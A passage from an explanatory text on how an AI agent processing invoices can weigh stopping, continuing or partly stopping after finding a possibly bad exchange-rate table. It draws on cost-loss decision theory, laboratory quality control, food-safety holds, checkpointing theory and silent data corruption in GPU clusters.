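Even a complete record of a result's inputs cannot list an input that should have been there but was not. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that store values derived from a person's records, such as a list of important contacts. One version tracked only the records that the model had cited. It detected every change in the person's definition of "important" but missed new records that should have been added to the list later. Another version tracked every source as a whole and wrongly flagged more than 99% of the values that had not changed. In the invoice run, a credit note that arrives after the agent has reported a total would be such a missing input.

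*MemShift* also separates noticing a change from correcting the value. Four open-weight models, asked to recalculate the changed values from the person's definitions, got at most 25% right, while exact code got at least 91%. A Claude model that saw every relevant record came close to the code. An agent that has found its affected totals should still recalculate them with code and a good table, since conversions are easy to program.

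### Marking doubtful records and keeping them

Deleting or overwriting a doubtful result destroys information that people may need later. In the PACMI experiments, one method had a language model rewrite outdated records in place. This method identified every fact that the new evidence replaced, but answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly, compared with 100% for PACMI. An accountant will also have questions about the past, such as which figure the payment software read at 09:00.

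The agent also has reason to keep results it doubts, because the doubt may turn out to be a false alarm. If a second check finds the table correct, the agent will need the original totals. De Kleer's database keeps statements that have lost their support because a later justification may restore them. Similarly, according to the Croatian *National recommendations of the Working Group for Postanalytics*, a medical laboratory that issues a corrected report must clearly label both the new report and the one it revoked.

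The agent should also keep the mark separate from the result. Tether works out which verdicts to withdraw each time the agent reads its memory, and leaves the stored verdicts unchanged. When the researchers instead wrote the withdrawals into the stored verdicts, the share of items published despite an upstream failure rose from 0.3% to 2.0%. A model reading the altered records left more failed items marked as passing in later updates.

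### Going back to the last good check

Without a dependency record, the agent can fall back on suspecting every result since the last good check, as with the measuring instrument that failed calibration.

Medical laboratories have a well-developed version of this method. They regularly test *control samples*, whose correct values they already know, on the machines that analyse patients' blood. Gruber, Hausch and Mueller (2024), in *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory*, describe what should happen when a control gives the wrong value:

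1. Staff test a fresh vial of the control material. If that passes, the old vial was bad and the machine is fine. Testing the old vial again proves little, since it could well pass by chance.
2. If the fresh vial also fails, the laboratory stops testing patients' samples or stops issuing reports.
3. Staff find the cause, correct it and run the control again.
4. They retest patients' samples on the corrected machine, starting with the most recent and working back in batches of ten, and correct any result that differs by a medically important amount. If even one result in a batch needs correcting, they retest another ten. They stop when a whole batch needs no correction.

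US federal rules require laboratories to evaluate all patient results obtained "since the last acceptable test run", according to Westgard QC's *Questions on Patient re-testing after being out-of-control*. Under the regulator's guidance, the laboratory must also find and correct the problem before it tests more patients. The international standard ISO 15189 also requires a laboratory to evaluate results since the last successful control, according to *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories*. *Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories* describes how some automated laboratories avoid having to re-evaluate earlier results by withholding each result until the next control passes.

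The number of results exposed depends on how many patients the laboratory tests between controls. Many laboratories used to run controls once a day or once a shift out of habit. According to *Analytical Sigma metrics*, a model that Curt Parvin published in 2008 made it possible to base the interval on how well the test performs. Performance here is a score called sigma, which is the largest acceptable error minus the test's usual bias, divided by its random variation, all in percentages. The study *Risk-based redesign of internal quality control procedures for emergency immunoassays*, which covered laboratories in China, used these limits:

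| Sigma score | Most patient samples between controls |
|---|---|
| 6 or more | 1,000 |
| 5 to 6 | 450 |
| 4 to 5 | 200 |
| Below 4 | 45 |

A failed control can therefore put from a few dozen to about 1,000 results in doubt. The number is larger for more reliable tests because their faults are less likely to produce a harmful error. For the same reason, an agent that rarely makes mistakes could have a very large number of earlier results in doubt.

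Laboratories can work back through earlier samples ten at a time because a lasting fault in a machine usually affects every sample it processes. The method is weaker when a fault comes and goes. Gruber and colleagues note that a brief fault, such as a clot in a pipette, may disappear before the next control and go undetected.

Working back from 04:00 and stopping at the first clean batch would also work badly for the invoice agent. Only 28% of the invoices since 23:00 are in foreign currency, so some batches of ten will contain none and look clean even if the table is bad. Suppose a bad table makes every conversion wrong and the foreign-currency invoices are scattered at random. About 4% of batches would then be all in dollars. With 50 batches to check, the agent would stop before reaching 23:00 more than 80% of the time and leave wrong totals in place.

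### The scope in the invoice run

The agent's record-keeping decides how many reported invoices it must treat as doubtful.

| What the agent knows | Reported results in doubt | Results that actually used the table |
|---|---|---|
| Which invoices it converted with the table | 140 | 140 |
| Only when it loaded the table | 500 | 140 |
| Neither | 800 | 140 |

With a full dependency record, the agent can list the 140 foreign-currency invoices it has reported since 23:00. The list would be shorter if some had independent support, as invoice 655 does. The agent could also use the record to limit a partial stop to the 110 pending invoices that need the table.

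Suppose instead that the agent stored only dollar totals, and its log shows only that it loaded the table at 23:00. It has to suspect all 500 invoices since then, although 360 of them never used the table. Unlike a laboratory machine, the table can't drift after the agent loads it, so if the table is the cause, the loading time is a firm limit on how far back the errors go.

If the log also doesn't show when the agent loaded the table, all 800 reported invoices are in doubt, although the number of wrong totals is the same in all three cases. At least 660 of the invoices are in doubt only because the agent kept poor records.

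Treating too many earlier results as affected is safe but wastes work. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three projects. One may already have a finished piece of software, another needs a valid audit receipt, and the third is a joint release that needs both. The agent then learns that the receipt is invalid. Leaving the plan unchanged has an expected loss of 1/4 on the paper's scale. Resetting both the software and audit projects cuts the loss to 1/8, which remains because the agent unnecessarily repeats the software work in half of the possible cases. Correcting only the receipt and whatever depends on it brings the loss to zero.

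A list of affected results that is too short leaves errors in use, and the agent may not notice. It can test the list by checking some of the 360 invoices recorded as not using the table. If any of them includes a conversion, the record is incomplete. Finding no errors in 30 invoices chosen at random would be reassuring, but about 30 of the other 330 could still be affected.

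## What it costs to stop, continue or stop in part

At 04:00, after one bank mismatch, the invoice agent estimates a 27% chance that the exchange-rate table is bad. It can list the invoices that depend on the table. Whether that chance is high enough to justify a hold depends on how much harm a hold would do compared with a wrong payment.

### The threshold

Holding an invoice costs $5 whether its total is right or wrong. Releasing it costs nothing if the total is right and $40 if it is wrong. The expected cost of releasing it, meaning the average over many such nights, is therefore $40 times the probability that the total is wrong. Write p for that probability, L for the loss from a wrong result in use and C for the cost of a hold. Holding is cheaper when

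p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L

Here C/L is 5/40, so the threshold is 12.5%. If a bad table makes every conversion wrong, each foreign-currency invoice has a 27% chance of being wrong. Releasing one costs $10.75 on average, more than twice the $5 cost of holding it.

So the agent should hold these invoices even though the table is probably fine. The hold will be unnecessary on 73% of such nights. At the threshold, seven in eight holds are unnecessary and the policy still breaks even.

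Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it back to a 1922 paper by Ångström and collects cost-loss ratios that others have estimated for real decisions, including 0.03 for protecting drying raisins from rain, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads, the same as for the invoices. People in these trades normally act on dangers that probably won't materialise. The loss can also be something other than money. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, apply the rule to a governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city, where the loss includes human suffering, though they point out that somebody still has to put a number on it.

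The simple rule assumes that a hold prevents the whole loss. In Richardson's more general version, the threshold is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting can still prevent. Suppose the agent's total has already gone to a supplier in a payment notice, and sending a wrong notice causes $15 of the $40 loss. A hold can now prevent only $25, so the threshold rises to 20%. A hold can prevent less of the loss the longer a wrong result has been in use.

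### What each choice costs

Of the 400 pending invoices, 110 need the table. The agent can carry on as before, stop everything, or hold the 110 and process the rest.

| Choice for the pending work | Cost of holds | Expected loss from wrong payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue and release everything | $0 | $1,182 | $1,182 |
| Full stop | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Partial stop, holding 110 | $550 | $0 | $550 |

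The partial stop costs less than half as much as either stopping fully or ignoring the doubt. The full stop costs $818 more than ignoring the doubt because it includes $1,450 for holding 290 dollar-denominated invoices that the table did not affect.

The agent has also reported 140 foreign-currency totals since it loaded the table. If it neither holds them nor warns anyone before the payments go out at 09:00, the expected loss is about $1,505. Holding them costs $700. Stopping all pending work but leaving the reported totals alone therefore has an expected cost of about $3,505, compared with $2,687 for continuing without mentioning the mismatch. The best plan is to hold 110 pending and 140 reported invoices, which costs $1,250.

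That plan depends on knowing which 140 invoices to hold. If the agent's log shows only when it loaded the table, it would have to hold all 500 invoices it has reported since then. That would cost $2,500, which is more than the cost of silence. Only 28% of the 500 used the table, so each has about a 7.5% chance of being wrong, which is below the 12.5% threshold for a hold. A record of which invoices depended on the table is worth about $805 on this one night. These figures cover only holds, and a message to the accounts staff costs far less than $2,500.

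A hold may also fail if payment software ignores the agent's flag or a clerk overrides it. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith add a compliance rate to the cost-loss model, the probability that people act on a warning they receive. If the flag blocks only half of the 140 payments, the expected cost is about $1,102, still less than if the agent said nothing. The compliance rate changes how much a hold saves but does not change the 12.5% threshold. This assumes that the compliance rate is fixed. If staff learn to ignore an agent that often raises false alarms, each false alarm has a further cost that the $5 does not include.

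### Checking one more invoice first

The agent could also compare a second foreign-currency invoice with the bank before deciding, then hold the invoices if that one also disagreed and release them if it matched. A second mismatch, which has a 28% chance of occurring, would raise the probability of a bad table to 87%, and a match would lower it to 3.7%.

For the 110 pending invoices, the expected cost of this plan is $271, made up of $153 for holds (28% of $550) and $118 for the nights when the check matches but the table is bad. That is about $279 less than the cost of holding straight away. The same calculation for the 140 reported invoices gives a saving of about $355. The check saves even more for an agent with poor records. If that agent holds all 500 invoices only after a second mismatch, its expected cost falls from $1,505 to about $846.

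Decision theorists call this saving the *value of information*. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to papers by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, and applies it to agents that interrupt a task to ask a question. Information has value only if it could change the decision. After two mismatches, a third bank check would have no value, because even a match would leave the probability of a bad table at 41%, and the agent would still hold the invoices.

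This gives a pair of thresholds, one on each side of the range in which a check is worthwhile. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives them for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat without testing. Applied to the 250 foreign-currency invoices, with a check that costs $20, the thresholds are:

| Probability that the table is bad | Cheapest choice |
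|---|---|
| Below about 1% | Release without checking |
| 1% to 57% | Check first |
| Above 57% | Hold without checking |

At a probability of 27%, the agent should check a second invoice. If it matches, the probability falls to 3.7%. That is still in the middle band, and a third check would save about another $213. If the third invoice also matches, the probability is about 0.4% and the agent can release everything.

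No check is worth more than one that always gives the right answer. *AquaMend* (2026), which covers agents that act in physical surroundings and may have to undo work based on a false belief, finds that checking first is better than undoing the work right away when the check costs less than (1 − q) × B, where q is the probability that the belief is false and B is the cost of undoing the work. With a 27% chance of a bad table and $1,250 of holds, the limit is $914. The bank check is worth a little over two-thirds of that, even with its errors.

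Some agents already use this kind of reasoning to decide when to question a person. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had an agent weigh the expected gain from a question against the burden on the user, instead of asking whenever its confidence fell below a fixed threshold. In four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this matched or beat hand-tuned thresholds. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests whether agents choose the right questions. It frames each task as an optimisation problem, so a solver can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision, and a good agent asks only about the facts that matter. At 04:00 nobody is there to answer, but the agent can apply the same test to its own lookups.

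### When to stop looking

An agent that can always make another check also needs a rule for when to stop checking. The theory of quickest detection deals with the trade-off between false alarms and delay, as the running sum for weak signs does. *Quickest Detection with Discretely Controlled Observations* (2012) traces the mathematics to Shiryaev in 1963 and gives the aim as minimising a weighted sum of the two. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) gives the solution to the classical problem, which is to keep watching until the probability of a change passes a fixed threshold and then stop.

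The invoice agent has an easier problem than the one in quickest detection, where each further observation adds a penalty if the fault is already present, and announcing a change ends the monitoring. The payments don't leave until 09:00, so a check at 04:10 doesn't delay them. The agent can hold the 140 reported invoices immediately and lift the hold if the next checks match. It can also move the 110 pending foreign invoices to the end of its queue. The 290 dollar invoices will keep it busy until about 06:54, so it doesn't have to decide about the foreign ones before then.

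If the agent checks first and holds afterwards, though, a crash or a lost connection in between leaves all 140 totals in the payment file.

### When a full stop wins, and when continuing does

The ranking of the three choices depends on the prices and on how far the fault might reach.

| Change to the example | Continue | Partial stop, holding 110 | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,182 | $550 | $2,000 |
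| Cause unknown, so all 400 invoices share the 27% risk | $4,299 | $3,666 | $2,000 |
| A wrong payment costs $1,000, and dollar invoices have a 1% chance of being wrong | $32,452 | $3,450 | $2,000 |
| A hold costs $15 | $1,182 | $1,650 | $6,000 |
| Correcting a wrong payment costs $10 | $296 | $550 | $2,000 |

A full stop is the best choice when the agent can't separate sound work from doubtful work. The break-even point is again 12.5%, so if the dollar totals have more than that chance of being wrong too, it is better to hold them as well. The chance could be that high if the agent has no idea what caused the mismatch, or if errors spread, for instance because each total goes into a running balance that the next invoices rely on.

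A factory line with a faulty machine is in a similar position, since everything it makes may be affected. Patil and Rattihalli (2009), in *Economic Design of Moving Average Control Chart*, modelled a line that either keeps producing or stops while staff deal with an alarm. In the model, stopping reduced the loss per unit of time by about 30%.

A full stop is also the better choice when outputs are irreversible and expensive. If nobody could recover a wrong payment and each one cost $1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.5%, and a 1% doubt about a dollar invoice would justify holding it. But this applies only to payments that haven't gone out. *AquaMend* notes that irreversible actions an agent has already carried out fall outside the comparison because no rollback can undo them, while cancelling a planned one may cost nothing.

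*Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that accounts for irreversibility when it scores an agent's possible actions. The agent can ask the user, search, make a change it can undo, or make one it can't. Each action's score is its chance of completing the task, minus a penalty for the interaction it takes and a larger or smaller penalty for the risk of an unauthorised irreversible change. The controller's training data came from copying a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and trying every permitted action at each. The method is promising, but the gain so far is modest. The controller improved the overall score of small Qwen models by at most 0.0575.

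Continuing is better when delay is expensive or correction is cheap. At 27%, a hold breaks even at a cost of $10.75 per invoice. If late payment costs the company a $15 discount on every invoice, the agent should release the foreign invoices even though it doubts the table. The cost of a long hold can also exceed that amount. If the $5 is a daily cost, a partial stop that lasts three days costs $15 an invoice, so a hold that was right at 04:00 on Monday may be a mistake by Thursday if nobody has the authority to end it.

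Claims that a correction will be cheap deserve some suspicion. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) reports results for business spreadsheet tasks in which an agent hit an error while working. On financial models, MiniMax M2.5 fixed at least one error in 47% of these tasks but finished only 9% correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed at least one in 50% and finished 45% correctly. Newer AI models have replaced both, but MiniMax M2.5's results show that an agent can fix an error it notices and still deliver a wrong spreadsheet. The $10 in the table has to cover everything that used the wrong total, and an agent can't know the cost until it has traced those uses.

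### The price of starting again

Resuming after a stop also takes effort. *RESCUE* (2026) analyzes this for robots whose monitoring software raises an alarm when an attempt seems to be failing. Stopping a doomed attempt early saves effort, but a false alarm discards a good attempt and requires a reset and a new one. Dividing the expected saving by the extra effort a false alarm causes gives a break-even false-alarm rate. If the monitor's actual rate is higher, the robot would do better to ignore its alarms. Operators can calculate the break-even rate from ordinary logs, and the same calculation would work for an agent that must reload files and re-establish where it was in the task after a full stop.

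How far back an agent goes to redo work affects how many resources it uses. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) measured the energy agents used to recover from tool failures. When a failure came late in the task, repeating only the interrupted turn used about 20% less energy per successful goal than an equivalent restart from the beginning. Resuming with the error notice still in view used about the same amount of energy as repeating the turn, within measurement uncertainty. Those failures were visible immediately, but the bad table entered the invoice run five hours before the mismatch, so repeating the last turn would produce the same wrong total.

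### Processing without releasing

In a partial stop, an agent can keep working but hold back the results. The invoice agent can convert the 110 remaining foreign invoices, save the totals as drafts and keep them out of the payment file. If the table turns out to be correct, staff can release the drafts at 10:00. If the agent stopped completely, it would still have more than an hour of processing to do after someone confirmed the table.

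The risk is wasted work. Let p be the probability that the agent will have to redo an invoice, w the loss if it does, and d the value of having the total ready if it doesn't. Processing the invoice now is worthwhile when p × w is less than (1 − p) × d. If p is 27%, that holds unless w is more than about 2.7 times d. Converting a currency takes almost no work, so the agent should go ahead. If each total required an expensive specialist review, it might be better to wait.

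The US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) requires meat and poultry producers to work this way. Before 2013, a producer could sell meat while FSIS was still testing a sample of it for dangerous bacteria, but had to recall the meat if the test came back positive. FSIS's *Not Applying the Mark of Inspection Pending Certain Test Results* (2012) ended this. A producer may now pack and label the meat and move it to another site, but may not sell it until the test comes back negative.

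FSIS estimated that the policy of holding tested products would cost $0.9 million to $1.4 million a year, much of it for storing imports and buying freezers. It estimated benefits of $12.8 million to $37.8 million a year, nearly all from avoiding recalls. Its tests had triggered 49 recalls in four years, and the estimate assumes that holding tested products would have prevented all of them. Even a third of the lowest benefit would be about three times the highest cost. The cost is low partly because, by FSIS's estimate, at least 79% of domestic plants in each size group already held tested products.

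The policy also allows a partial stop. A small plant can make a small batch for testing, clean its equipment, and then make and ship other batches, provided it can show that they are independent of the tested one. For raw beef, FSIS doesn't accept cleaning alone as proof, because batches made before and after it may contain meat from the same source. The invoice agent has the same problem with the table. Restarting the program between invoices would not make them independent if it read the same rates before and after the restart.

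FSIS exempts producers from holding poultry while it tests for drug residues, because the batches are very large, holding them is costly, and past tests have rarely found a problem. In the threshold, C is high and p is low. FSIS said it would reconsider if it began to find illegal residues.

### When the probability is a guess

The 27% comes from assumed rates that a real agent might not know. To use the threshold, though, the agent only needs to know whether the probability is above 12.5%. After one mismatch, it is above 12.5% if more than about one table in 127 is bad. An agent that thinks the rate of bad tables is between one in 20 and one in 100 can therefore hold the invoices without a more precise estimate.

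The decision is more sensitive to how often a good table produces a mismatch, which is 5% in the example. If bank fees and typing errors caused mismatches on more than about 13% of invoices with a good table, one mismatch would leave the probability below the threshold, and releasing would be cheaper.

Short records cause a different problem. Suppose the agent's log covers 30 earlier tables, none of them bad. If the agent uses the observed rate as its estimate, the chance of a bad table is zero, and no number of mismatches will ever change that. Katz and Ehrendorfer object on similar grounds to weather forecasts that turn a count from a limited number of simulations directly into a probability, and they recommend a Bayesian estimate that allows for the uncertainty. A simple version that starts by treating every possible rate of bad tables as equally likely gives a chance of 1 in 32 after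 30 good ones. One mismatch then raises it to 37%. That starting assumption is probably too pessimistic for exchange-rate tables, but it lets mismatches change the agent's estimate.

### Errors that arrive together

If each of the 110 pending invoices had its own separate 27% chance of being wrong, the expected cost of releasing them would still be $1,182, and the actual cost would almost always be within a few hundred dollars of that. With a shared table, the actual cost is either nothing or $4,400. The shared table makes a large loss more likely, but it also makes a check much more useful. The agent can learn something about all 110 totals from one comparison with the bank, whereas with separate errors it would learn about only one.

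Correlated errors are harmful when they affect the checks as well as the work. An agent might ask three copies of itself whether the table looks right and treat three approvals as strong evidence. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the cost of running agents, shows why an average error rate is not enough to justify this. If the copies always make the same mistakes, three approvals are no better evidence than one.

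Different models can share blind spots too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to predict whether coding agents built on the same models would succeed at 100 difficult tasks. Before any work began, all three made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When asked to look for problems, the models agreed on only 44% of the tasks, but 38% of their shared predictions were correct. So asking another model may be much less useful than checking the central bank's published rates.

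### Losses too large to average

The $40 is an average, and errors on a few of the invoices may cost far more than errors on the rest. At a 27% probability of error, it is worth holding any foreign invoice on which an error would cost more than $18.61, and the agent can release the others. If the second check matches and the probability drops to 3.7%, the limit rises to about $134. The agent can then release most invoices and hold only the few on which an error would be expensive.

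Deciding by expected cost also assumes that the company can absorb a large loss one night and recover it over other nights. Richardson shows that a person who is averse to risk should act at a lower probability than C/L. Suppose the company has $10,000 of spare cash, exactly what it would lose if all 250 foreign invoices were wrong, and values money by its square root, a common way to model risk aversion. The probability at which it should choose the $1,250 hold then falls from 12.5% to about 6.5%.

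An agent that learns from experience may learn to make the wrong choice here. Releasing the invoices is better than holding them on 73% of nights, so a system that learned only which choice usually wins would release them. Liu and colleagues identify this weakness in their own method, which tried each action only once at each decision point. They show that training on such results can favour the action that wins more often over the one with the better average outcome. Rarer losses make the misleading run of successes longer.

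For an error that would cost $100,000, the threshold is 0.005%, and no agent can estimate a probability that precisely. In such cases, a fixed rule, such as holding every payment above a certain size until a person approves it, is safer than a calculation.

### An agent that misjudges its own reliability

Using the threshold also requires an accurate probability, and agents tend to overrate their work. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, a second GPT-5.2-Codex agent reviewed each finished piece of code and estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but the actual rate was 35%. Newer models may judge themselves better. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same bias with three ways of asking for confidence, and suggests that an agent that has committed to an action has a reason to justify it. An agent with this bias would release results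 that it should hold.

An agent's growing doubt is no more reliable. Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each task. Confidence fell during 71% of the GPT runs and 97% of the Claude runs, but it fell by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Such doubt should barely change the estimated probability that a result is wrong. A disagreement with the bank is much better evidence because it comes from outside the agent.

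Anyone with a record of the agent's past estimates and how the work turned out can rescale the estimates to match the outcomes. Richardson recommends this for weather forecasts. For GPT, rescaling the reviewer's estimates reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 42 percentage points to 1, but the reviewer was still only slightly better than chance at telling good code from bad. Rescaling mostly moved its estimates towards the overall success rate, and a threshold applied to nearly identical estimates gives the same answer for every result.

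Asking the reviewer to hunt for bugs helped some models distinguish good code from bad, although the differences were too small to be sure of. It raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 a task, which is little next to a $5 hold. Training can also help. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded an agent in a simulated household for confidence that matched its eventual success, and the gap between confidence and success fell from 42 points to under 12. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much less able to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task, which is what the invoice agent needs to do at 04:00.

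## Saving and checking work so that a late finding costs less

By 04:00 the invoice agent has limited options, and the consequences of a late finding depend partly on how often it saved and checked its work earlier in the night. Supercomputer engineers have a theory of how often a long job should save and check its work. They needed one because a machine with 100,000 parts can fail every few hours even if each part lasts a century on average.

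### The interval between saves

A job that saves too often wastes time saving, and one that saves too rarely has a lot to redo after a crash. J. W. Young published the standard compromise in 1974, and Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, give a short derivation. Let C be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, μ the mean time between errors, and T the working time between saves. Saving takes up about C/T of the time. A crash strikes halfway through an interval on average, so once in every μ the job has to redo T/2 of work. The share of time wasted is therefore about

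C/T + T/(2μ)

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

T = √(2Cμ)

If a save takes 3 minutes and errors strike every 600 minutes on average, the best interval is √3,600, or 60 minutes.

| Interval between saves | Time spent saving | Time spent redoing work | Total waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
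| 60 minutes | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 120 minutes | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% |

An interval that is wrong by a factor of two adds only 2.5 percentage points of waste. That helps, because people often don't know μ. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues suggest starting from a guess, shortening the interval if a failure occurs before the first save, and lengthening it after several intervals without one. This method is risky for silent errors, because a job that hasn't detected its errors will overestimate μ and save too rarely.

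### How the detection delay affects saving

Young's formula assumes that errors are detected immediately. Suppose instead that detection takes 120 minutes on average. The job has to return to the last checkpoint saved before the error, so on average it loses 30 minutes of work done before the error and 120 minutes done after it.

The delay does not change the best interval, which is still 60 minutes. It adds the same 120 minutes to the time lost to each error however often the job saves, so changing the interval cannot reduce it. Aupy and colleagues compare the delay to extra downtime after a crash. They disproved a formula by Lu, Zheng and Chien that added the mean delay to μ, which would give about 66 minutes here. If errors and delays both follow exponential distributions, the best interval doesn't depend on the delay at all. For other distributions, this is a good approximation as long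 as the delay is much shorter than the time between errors.

The result also assumes that the job keeps every checkpoint and can tell which ones predate the error. A job that keeps only the latest few may find that all of them are corrupt, and then it has to start again from the beginning. For a job that keeps k checkpoints and has a mean delay of d, Aupy and colleagues show that the probability of this, given an error, is at most

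e^(−(k−1)T/d)

| Checkpoints kept | Upper limit on the risk that all are corrupt |
|---|---|
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 22% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 6 | 8% |
| 7 | 5% |

These figures use the 60-minute interval and the 120-minute delay. They slightly overstate the risk because the bound is calculated as if every error occurred at the end of an interval. If errors are spread evenly through the interval, the risk is about 48% for two checkpoints and 4% for seven.

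Quicker saves can make the problem worse. Aupy and colleagues model a ten-day job that keeps its three latest checkpoints, on a machine that has an error about every nine hours. When a save takes ten minutes, the best interval is about 100 minutes, and the job has a 1 in 2,617 chance of losing everything. When a save takes one minute, the formula recommends saving at least every 35 minutes. The three checkpoints then cover a much shorter period, and the chance of losing everything rises to one in two. To bring it down to 1 in 10,000, the job has to wait about 111 minutes between saves, which raises its waste from under 10% to 15%. Keeping a few older checkpoints instead of only the latest ones should also help, but Aupy and colleagues leave that for later research.

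### Checking before saving

Their remedy is to check the work immediately before each save. If the check passes, the job saves the verified state and can delete the previous one. If the check fails, the error must have occurred since the last save, and the job returns to that save. A single checkpoint is then enough, and nobody has to work out when the error happened.

The best interval changes slightly. A crash wastes half an interval on average, but a check at the end of the interval finds a silent error only then, so the job has to redo all of it. If a check takes time V, the waste is (V + C)/T + T/μ, and the best interval is

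T = √(μ(V + C))

With a 20-second check, this gives about 45 minutes and about 15% waste. Without checks, a mean delay of 120 minutes would raise the waste to about 30%, even if the job kept every checkpoint.

If checks are much cheaper than saves, it pays to add some between saves. With three evenly spaced checks per save, an error in the first third of the interval costs a third of the work, one in the second third costs two-thirds, and one in the last third costs all of it. The average is two-thirds instead of the whole. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2017), in *Coping with silent errors in HPC applications*, show that the best number of checks per save is

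m = √(C/V)

A 3-minute save takes nine times as long as a 20-second check, so the job should check three times per save, ideally checking every 20 minutes and saving every 60. The lowest possible waste is approximately √(2C/μ) + √(2V/μ), or 10% plus 3.3%. Young's formula gives the same 10% for crashes, so silent errors add only 3.3 points, provided that the check catches every one.

For an agent, though, checking often takes longer than saving. It can copy a file of totals almost instantly, but comparing a total with the bank takes longer and may cost money. A job can then save several times per check. In the 2013 calculations, a check that took five times as long as a save was worth running at every second save, and one that took about 17 times as long at every third.

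After a failed check, the job has to test the unchecked saves to find the last good one. It can test the middle one first and then halve the remaining range each time. The invoice agent could find the first wrong total among its 140 reported foreign-currency invoices this way in at most eight comparisons, as long as every later total is also wrong and the bank records are reliable. This is much faster than working back in batches to the last good check.

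Real checks miss some errors and raise some false alarms. The survey by Bautista-Gomez and colleagues finds them worth using anyway, and recommends spacing them unevenly and choosing the ones that are most accurate for the time they take. An error missed just before a save does more damage than one missed elsewhere, because the job stores the bad state as verified and deletes the last good copy. If the invoice agent compared one foreign total with the bank before each save, a bad table would pass the first check 10% of the time. An agent that relies on a check like this should still keep several checkpoints.

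### Silent errors in data centres

A processor can keep running while making errors, although most software assumes that it either works or stops. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) describes processors at Google that passed their manufacturing tests and still made occasional errors in calculation. The same year, Meta reported finding hundreds of faulty processors in tests of hundreds of thousands of machines.

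More recent figures suggest the problem has grown. Meta (2025) estimates about one silent fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older kind of random bit flip, and attributes the increase to denser chips. Its slowest routine test takes 45 to 60 days to cover all its machines, and an error in AI training can take weeks or months to show any effect.

Training a large language model is especially exposed, because thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most of the work, exchange results at every step. *SDCs* are "silent data corruptions", the industry's name for these errors. Several teams have now measured how often they occur:

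- *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) attributes 37 unexpected interruptions, 5.5% of the total, to numerical problems or silent corruption in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs.
- Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs at ByteDance in 35 million GPU-hours. For a job on 10,000 GPUs, that is about one incident every eight days.
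- Google's Gemini team had estimated one every week or two, according to Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*.

These faults are hard to reproduce. Lei and colleagues ran a small training program 50 times on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs that ByteDance engineers started from the same checkpoint. At least six showed sudden jumps in the loss (the error score that training tries to reduce), but at different steps. The third and fourth runs were clean, so an engineer who had stopped after those might have blamed chance.

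Zheng and colleagues also studied 23 defective GPUs. Standard stress tests miss more than 60% of such devices, and testing before deployment caught only a quarter of the cases. About 40% of the cases appeared roughly a year after deployment, so a device that passed its checks when new may not be reliable later. They estimate that a fault that visibly disturbs every training step spoils at most one checkpoint before someone notices, while one that does so once in 10,000 steps spoils ten or more. In the second case, they estimate that finding the GPU responsible by rerunning the work would take about three times as much computing as training the model.

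Errors that are hard to notice can do more harm than obvious ones. Xia and colleagues deliberately corrupted calculations while training two small language models. Some faults made the loss jump, but later training mostly repaired the damage. Faults in the part of the model that decides which earlier words to attend to hardly moved the loss at first, yet left the largest differences at the end. Xia and colleagues therefore calculate that part twice and only monitor the rest, which adds 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. The invoice agent could divide its effort similarly. A misplaced decimal point in one total would probably stand out, but an exchange rate that is 2% off produces believable totals all night, so the rate is worth checking directly.

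Lei and colleagues limit the overhead of checking by using two tests. A quick one runs during training and flags suspicious calculations, and a slower one confirms them while the GPUs would otherwise be idle. The system slowed training by 0.86%.

Some companies also use a partial stop. Zheng and colleagues compare copies of the model that process identical data, remove the group of machines whose results differ, and resume training within an hour, then look for the defective GPU separately. Meta describes a similar scheme that reruns randomly chosen steps on spare machines. If the results differ, only the machines involved are taken out of use for investigation, while the others continue with replacements.

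### Why an agent needs different checks

Young's formula assumes that errors arrive at random, at a steady rate and independently of each other. Even hardware failures don't quite follow this pattern. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues cite a study of nine systems, all of which had periods of frequent failures, and give the example of a broken cooling system that crashes one computer after another.

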